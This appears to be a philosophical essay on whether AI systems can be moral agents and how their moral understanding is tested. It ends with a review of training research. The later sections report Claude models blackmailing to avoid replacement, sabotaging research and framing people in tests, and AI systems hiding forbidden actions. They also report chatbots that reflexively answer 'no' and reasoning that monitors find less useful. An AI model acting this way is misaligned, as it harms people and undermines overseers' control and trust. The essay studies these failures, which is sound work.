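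Ruffo also argues that robots can't be moral agents because they aren't free. A robot that can't disobey its program isn't responsible for what it does, and one that could disobey would be immoral, so we would get rid of it. But Ruffo says that people have a duty to disobey immoral orders, and by that standard a robot that refused such an order would be doing the right thing. Language models do refuse some requests. Their developers trained them to, which is a reason to doubt that the refusals are free, although parents also train their children to refuse some requests.

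### Morality without a mind

Stahl and Ruffo both assume that a moral agent needs a mind of some kind, but Floridi and Sanders (2004) deny this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They separate whether something does good or evil from whether it is responsible. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules that govern those changes. It is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. They call this "mind-less morality" because it doesn't require free will, feelings or any other mental states.

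A hypothetical hospital pump gives more painkiller when the patient presses a button, reduces the dose by itself at night, and gradually learns how much each patient needs. If the threshold is 10 milligrams an hour, the pump is good as long as it never exceeds that, and evil if it gives 12 in even a single hour.

"Evil" seems the wrong word for a faulty pump, because nobody can hold a pump accountable. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the usual view that a moral agent is accountable for its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders deliberately set accountability aside. The practical advantage is that a hospital can decide that a machine is doing harm without first settling whether it has a mind, but the hospital could also do this by calling the pump dangerous.

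Whether the pump is an agent depends on who is describing it. A nurse sees a machine that changes its own rules, while the engineer who wrote the code may see one fixed rule for adjusting doses. Floridi and Sanders accept this, saying that agency is relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer takes into account. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the same idea against them, arguing that if the designer can see that a machine's basic rules never change, the machine is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

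David Davenport, in *Moral Mechanisms* (2012), requires more of an agent than Floridi and Sanders do. He thinks morality exists for the well-being of a social group, whatever its members are made of. A moral agent has to predict how its actions will affect others, compare the results and sometimes put others first, all of which requires a model of itself. He considers a biological body more a handicap than a requirement, since people get tired, bored and forgetful. Like Danaher, he judges by behaviour, and he points out that we reward search-and-rescue dogs even though they may not intend to do good.

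The pump and the rescue dog are good evidence that something can do good without understanding morality, but not that it can reason about morality without understanding. Somebody had to set the pump's limit at 10 milligrams and know why more would be bad. The pump's goodness depends on that person, much as the meaning of ink depends on a reader. Davenport's agent would have to judge for itself what counts as harming someone, so it would face the same difficulty as Stahl's computer.

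### Whether cruel acts have a pattern

Many words for harm both describe an act and condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls words like "cruel", "generous" and "rude" *thick*. "Bad" and "wrong" are *thin*, because they evaluate an act but barely describe it.

Cruelty is hard to define in neutral terms. "Causing physical pain" wrongly includes dentists and leaves out a child who cruelly persuades the class to ignore a new pupil. "Deliberately upsetting someone" covers the child, but also an actor in a tragedy. "Deliberately upsetting someone for no good reason" is closer, but it isn't neutral, because calling a reason good is an evaluation.

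In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that this difficulty is not just a shortage of words. Applied to "cruel", his argument goes as follows:

1. If "cruel" meant a neutral description plus disapproval, someone could learn which acts are cruel from the description alone, without understanding what people have against them.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding what people have against cruel acts.
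3. Therefore "cruel" does not divide into a neutral description and disapproval.

McDowell asked readers to consider an outsider to a community's moral outlook, such as someone who can't even imagine why anybody would object to a sexual display. This person could memorise everything people had called "lewd" so far, but would keep guessing wrongly about new cases.

Language models learn to apply thick words to new cases, even though they look like extreme outsiders. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) included virtues in a test of moral judgement and found that models already had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict people's answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models form distinct moral concepts during pretraining, arranged much as they are in human judgements.

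This is strong evidence against the view that a machine can't learn to use these words, but it doesn't clearly refute McDowell. A model might have found a neutral pattern in cruel acts. Or it might have learned why people object to cruelty, since its training text is full of their objections, and in that case it isn't an outsider. Training a model on text without any evaluations could help settle the question, but this would be hard to do because very little text about people would be left.

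A person can understand why others object to something without sharing their view. An anthropologist can learn a society's word for a kind of dishonour by imagining how its members see things, and still think the idea is nonsense. A model might understand "cruel" in a similar way, if it can do something equivalent to imagining the point of view of the people who use the word.

Some philosophers go further than McDowell's argument and hold that cruel acts share no neutral pattern at all, a claim known as *shapelessness*. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that we learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be mysterious if the cases had nothing in common. Defenders can answer that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, and that we learn to recognise it. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also finds no compelling argument against shapelessness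 in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's work.

Language models provide a new argument against shapelessness, the view that no test stated in morally neutral terms can pick out the acts that count as cruel. A model's calculations are neutral arithmetic, so if a model classified every described act as cruel or not cruel just as competent speakers do, its weights would amount to a neutral test for cruelty, even if the test was billions of numbers long. A defender of shapelessness can reply that nobody could see from those numbers why the acts belong together without already knowing what cruelty is.

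Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that any of this is special to morality. He points out that a pattern too complex for us to state would still be a pattern. He also argues that many non-evaluative words may be just as shapeless. Pains, for example, may have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological words. If he is right, "cruel" is difficult for a machine in much the same way as many ordinary words, and the difficulty is no special reason to think machines can't reason about morality.

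### What "wrong" refers to

A thin word like "wrong" raises a different problem, because people who use it in the same way can still disagree completely about which acts are wrong. In 1988 the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that moral words get their reference much as "water" does. People used "water" to refer to H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O guided their use of the word. Similarly, "wrong" would refer to whatever property of actions guides our use of it, even if we haven't identified that property.

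Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where people use "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. If a visitor from Earth says "there is no water in this lake" and a local says "yes, there is", they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different substances.

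On Moral Twin Earth, people use "wrong" just as we do, to criticise one another, teach their children and decide what not to do. But a different property guides their use. Suppose that ours turns out to be causing more suffering than necessary, and theirs is violating a duty to someone. A man pushes the old lady in front of a lorry because nothing else will stop it from hitting five children. The visitor from Earth says that this was not wrong, and the local says that it was. Horgan and Timmons's argument, applied to this case, is:

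1. If Boyd's theory is correct, the visitor and the local mean different things by "wrong", so they aren't disagreeing.
2. They are disagreeing.
3. Therefore Boyd's theory is not correct.

Most people find it natural to say that the two disagree, since one would condemn the man and the other wouldn't. Some philosophers conclude that "wrong" gets its meaning from its practical role, as the word a community uses to rule actions out. Others defend theories like Boyd's by replying that two people can disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different things. Janice Dowell argues that our intuitions about what an imaginary people's words mean are weak evidence, because we don't speak their language.

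Language models could produce a case like Moral Twin Earth. Suppose one company's raters reward answers that minimise suffering and another's reward answers that respect duties. The first company's assistant says that pushing the old lady was not wrong, and the second's says that it was. If Boyd's theory applies to them, they may be using "wrong" for different properties rather than disagreeing. That seems as odd as it did on Moral Twin Earth, provided that each assistant also acts on its verdict, for example by refusing to help with what it calls wrong. If the verdict affects only what an assistant writes next, there is less reason to say that the two disagree about what to do.

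The assistants could also have inherited the reference of "wrong" from the people who wrote their training text. Then both would be talking about the same thing we are, and at least one would be mistaken. This fits how we normally treat their answers, since we argue with an assistant's moral verdict and don't just note that it uses the word differently. It also avoids the unwelcome result that "wrong" means only "what the raters disapprove of", in which case the raters could never teach a model a moral mistake.

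### Moral words in quotation marks

People can apply a moral word correctly without making a moral judgement. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality may still be able to say which films are "lewd", meaning only that other people would call them that. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare called this an "inverted-commas" use.

Some philosophers think that psychopaths use all moral words like this. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical signs include little empathy, little remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. Many psychopaths can say that theft and assault are wrong, but this seems to have little effect on what they do. The argument runs:

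1. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong has at least some motivation not to do it.
2. Psychopaths call acts wrong without having any such motivation.
3. Therefore psychopaths do not sincerely judge that those acts are wrong, and by "wrong" they mean only what other people call wrong.

Moral judgement may not require motivation. A severely depressed man may believe that he ought to visit his sick mother and feel no motivation to go, but he still knows what "ought" means. The philosopher David Brink argues that someone could fully understand morality and not care about it. On his view, psychopaths may know exactly what "wrong" means.

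Psychologists have looked for evidence with a task that separates moral rules from conventions. Even young children tend to say that if a teacher allowed it, talking in class would be fine but hitting someone would still be wrong. In 1995 James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not make the distinction. Surprisingly, they treated the conventional rules as moral ones, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

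In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of the test of telling moral rules from conventions in which calling everything seriously wrong would not improve their results. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. This makes it doubtful that psychopaths lack the concept of a moral wrong, although some may not use it as other people do.

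A language model that has only been pretrained seems a clearer case of the inverted-commas use. It can continue a sermon or a racist speech, and in each it will call "wrong" whatever the speaker would. Further training can make an assistant refuse to do things that it calls wrong, which gives its verdicts some of the influence on action that psychopaths' verdicts seem to lack. That influence is not always reliable. For example, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in some of its tests. A tendency to refuse also does not establish that the assistant cares about anyone.

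Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up its moral views from Twitter users in 2016. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a cancer and also said that it loved feminism. Olson argues that a system like this can hold a correct moral belief only by luck, because it would just as easily have learned the opposite. It can answer "what does this population think should be done?" but not "what do I think should be done?"

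Olson proposes adapting the psychologists' task to find out which question a system is answering. Researchers would first train the system on ordinary judgements, then on the same judgements reversed. After the second round, the system should accept shorts at funerals but still judge it wrong to hit people with a bat, however many examples label that as fine.

To make a system resist in this way, Olson would have its designers supply basic principles, such as the worth of human beings. Olson admits that the system might then simply be trusting its designers instead of Twitter. But principles can be applied to cases that a list of verdicts doesn't cover. A boy who is only forbidden to hit his brother with a bat hasn't been told that bricks are forbidden too, but he can work that out for himself if his parent starts by explaining why his brother matters and how a bat would hurt him.

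## Tests of moral understanding in AI systems

A boy who works out for himself that he mustn't hit his brother with a brick either has some *moral understanding*, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that lets him judge and explain new cases. Alison Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. If an act is wrong for some reason, a person who understands why it is wrong can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
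2. explain it in their own words
3. conclude from the reason that the act is wrong
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case in which the reason is different
5. give the reason when told only that the act is wrong
6. give the right reason in the similar case

Someone can know that an act is wrong and still lack most of these abilities. Suppose a man believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend he trusts told him so. If the friend is right, the man may know that it is wrong, but he does not know whether he should also give up eggs or leather. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several explanations of why relying on others for moral verdicts can seem odd, including that we should be using our own moral understanding.

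Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and Hills's account can't explain why a person's own experience matters so much in gaining it. Someone who was bullied at school may notice cruelty that others miss, yet struggle to say what is cruel about it. This is a good reason not to take a clumsy explanation as proof that understanding is missing. Hills's list is still more useful for testing AI systems, because researchers can test each ability without knowing what, if anything, a system has experienced.

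### A program that always says no

A patient with advanced cancer refuses another round of chemotherapy. She knows it might give her a few more weeks, but she would rather spend her time at home. Her doctor asks an AI system whether to give her the treatment anyway. The right answer is no, because she understands the choice and it is hers to make.

A program that prints "no" in reply to every question gets this case right, although it has none of the abilities Hills describes. It can't explain its answer or draw a conclusion from a reason. Changing the case shows its limits. If the patient is unconscious after a road accident, has never refused treatment and will die without surgery, the doctor should operate, but the program still prints "no". If the cancer patient refuses only because she has confused the drug with one that killed her uncle, "no" is still correct, because the doctor shouldn't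 treat her today. But the doctor should also clear up the mistake and ask her again, and the program's answer leaves that out.

Some changes to a case should not affect the answer, such as moving the patient from room 12 to room 14. The program passes that test perfectly, so a steady answer is evidence of moral understanding only if the system also changes its answer when it should.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that did better. A medical ethicist scores how strongly each possible response to a case bears on four duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and picks the right response. MedEthEx then finds a rule that fits all of the ethicist's verdicts and applies it to new cases. It could probably tell the accident from the refusal. But a person has to supply the scores, which includes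 deciding that a confused refusal counts for less than an informed one, so MedEthEx relies on reasons that a person has already found and weighed. It also can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, because it needs one answer for each training case.

### How people rate a model's explanations

Language models work without scores and can explain their verdicts fluently. Aharoni and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations, without disclosing that GPT-4 had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed.

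Other researchers set a harder test by comparing AI advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. Such a preference may partly reflect writing style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that tried to control for style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before it gave advice on 20 dilemmas from the column.

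These results are impressive, but they measure only whether people like an explanation, which is at most the second ability on Hills's list. Developers train models on people's preferences among answers, so we should expect models to write explanations that people prefer. Models have also explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then written lines that didn't rhyme, so a good moral explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it.

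A model may also have learned how people answer moral questions, including when those answers are hard to justify. *A moral Turing test* collected yes-or-no judgements and written justifications from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. People are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others if they must push the victim than if they can act from a distance. The models showed the same pattern. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the pushing matters morally, and a model could reproduce the pattern without having a view on that.

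### Wording that should not matter

Relabelling the options in a moral dilemma should not change the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" substantially affected models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about which moral judgements models make can't be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the results. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* lists two such biases, a preference for an option because of its position and a preference for a particular label such as "A".

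Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave realistic moral dilemmas to several leading chatbots and to samples of Americans. The chatbots favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased, which people did not. A chatbot with this bias might answer "no" when an employee asks "Should I report my colleague?" and also when she asks "Should I keep quiet?" Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the later stages of training and found that the biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

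Favouring inaction may be reasonable. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen, and a model that gives this distinction more weight than most people do might be applying a stricter standard. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, so removing them from a model won't always improve its decisions. The habit of saying "no" can't be defended in this way, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the employee's question mentions reporting or keeping quiet. A model that reverses its advice for that reason is, to that extent, behaving like the program that always prints "no".

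Developers have since replaced the models tested in these experiments. Newer ones may be more consistent, but their better explanations aren't enough to show that they are.

### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The program that always says no performs well with the cancer patient but has no moral competence.

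Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, whose relevance varies with context. And a system used worldwide has to deal with its users' disagreements about morality. They recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For the cancer patient, an adversarial test might put her confusion about the drug in the middle of a long set of notes, where a model that only imitated doctors' usual answers would probably miss it. A confirmatory test might check that the model's answer changes when her confusion is cleared up and stays the same when her room number changes.

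The philosopher Joshua May of the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) co-wrote the paper. UAB illustrates the stakes with the example of relying on an AI model to decide who gets an organ transplant. The paper argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when people use it on a large scale. That seems right, since a hospital can't check every possible case in advance.

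Few existing tests measure competence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that they concentrated on whether models match human verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further weaknesses. Researchers usually give models a scenario with the moral features already highlighted, and they rarely test whether a model notices that it needs more information. For example, a good adviser might want to know what the cancer patient thinks the drug does before commenting on her refusal.

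Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could pick out the relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a coherent judgement and recognise what information was missing. They compared six leading models with professional philosophers and with people untrained in ethics. On the usual kind of scenario, the models generally did better than the untrained people. But when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

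This reversal is good evidence that the usual scenarios make the models look better than they are, and it gives some support to Stahl's worry about the old lady on the pavement. Several of the six models did worse, but not all, so the weakness doesn't seem unavoidable in language models.

Competence is even harder to establish when researchers can't see a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers read what the model took into account. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can reach a moral verdict without writing out the steps, the reasons it writes may have had little to do with the verdict.

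### Teaching behaviour and teaching reasons

Another approach is to vary what a model is taught and test how widely it applies what it learned. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training Anthropic's models on good behaviour with training them on the reasons for it. They wanted to stop Claude from using blackmail when threatened with replacement, as it did in some of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials.

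The main comparison used three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials on average.

Kutasov and colleagues began by training almost directly on the tests. They generated scenarios with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and collected about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these responses reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in these responses, but it more often discussed its values and why the unethical option was wrong. Training on the new responses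 reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

They also tried examples that looked much less like the tests, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a user responsible for protecting a power grid from hackers wants to let automatic defences do more without human approval. The assistant asks what caused an earlier blackout, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says that the people who run the grid should decide.

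| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Cases like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| More cases of the same kind, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like the tests. Its effects also generalized better. In Anthropic's separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best, while training on cases like the tests did not improve the results. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved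 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that reasons carry over and cases don't. The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is the cleanest evidence for reasons, because the scenarios were alike and the assistant behaved well in both sets, but it concerns only the tests that those scenarios imitated. The advice carried over further, but it differed from the cases in several ways at once. It covered other situations, it gave the AI another role, and Claude had rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, training on advice left the rate at 19 per cent, so talking about ethics was not enough, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

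Kutasov and colleagues also taught models reasons without using any conversations. They took models that had only been pretrained and trained them on documents discussing the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and were not specifically about blackmail. Even so, the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

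A model might learn to recite the constitution without being guided by it. The researchers found that models that remembered it better also tended to answer open questions about values better and to blackmail less, so the documents had done more than improve recitation. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The gap resembles Olson's distinction between knowing what a population thinks should be done and thinking it oneself.

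Claude Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to sabotage a cancer research project when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to how AIs behave in fiction. They may well be right, but the AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

### How far such training usually carries

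Other research has had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's behaviour by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Documents about bad behaviour made the model worse on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their gains survived further training. The documents may explain the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues' results depended heavily on the quality and variety of the training text.

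Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that training a model on documents can change what it later learns from examples. They trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same training on behaviour, and the models ended up with different values. Documents might therefore help with Bennett and Maruyama's problem of several rules fitting the same examples, by steering a model from the rule about skaters to the wider one about injury.

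Training aimed at one fault can also reduce it outside the tests that developers used to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still helped on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

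But Lindsey reported in a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. The update is compatible with the May results, which show that some training can generalise well beyond the situations it covers, but it is a better guide to what usually happens because it draws on a wider range of behaviour than three tests and a set of audits. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

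### What wide transfer would show

Suppose Anthropic or another developer did find training that carried over reliably, so that learning to give advice about power grids and copyright disputes changed how a model behaved in situations nobody had anticipated. The model would have to be responding to something the old and new cases had in common, as Hills's fourth ability requires, because a stored list of verdicts couldn't produce this change. This transfer would also be evidence of the kind of internal organisation that Beckmann and Queloz look for.

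The feature the cases shared might still not be what makes the acts wrong. In all three of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, a model passes if it refrains from doing something, so a model that had only become more timid would also improve. Alternatively, the training might have taught the model to play a more conscientious character. Kutasov and colleagues expected the documents to have an effect like this, because teaching a model some of a character's traits can bring out the rest. Timidity can't fully explain the improvement, since Anthropic reports that the models trained on documents also did more that was actively admirable. The character explanation is harder to rule out, but it may be compatible with understanding. Playing a conscientious person well in a completely new situation requires working out what such a person would do, although it doesn't require caring about anyone.

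Poor transfer would also be ambiguous. A person who understands why lying is wrong may still lie when frightened, and we would call that weakness, not ignorance. A model could correctly judge that blackmail is wrong, explain why to a user, and then commit it when it faces replacement. Some models in the blackmail tests wrote that what they were considering could count as blackmail, but went ahead because their goal seemed more important. They had noticed the relevant fact but given it too little weight, which is a different failure from not noticing it. To tell these failures apart, researchers would have to test both what a model advises and what it does in the same situation.

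Tests would also need cases in which holding back is wrong. An overly cautious model would leave the cancer patient alone and let the accident victim die. Caution would be a much less plausible explanation if a model respected the cancer patient's refusal, recommended operating on the accident victim, and suggested another conversation with the cancer patient after learning that the patient had confused two drugs. If the model could also identify which fact had changed its answer, and did as well with patients whose cases aren't in any textbook, it would have most of the abilities on Hills's list.
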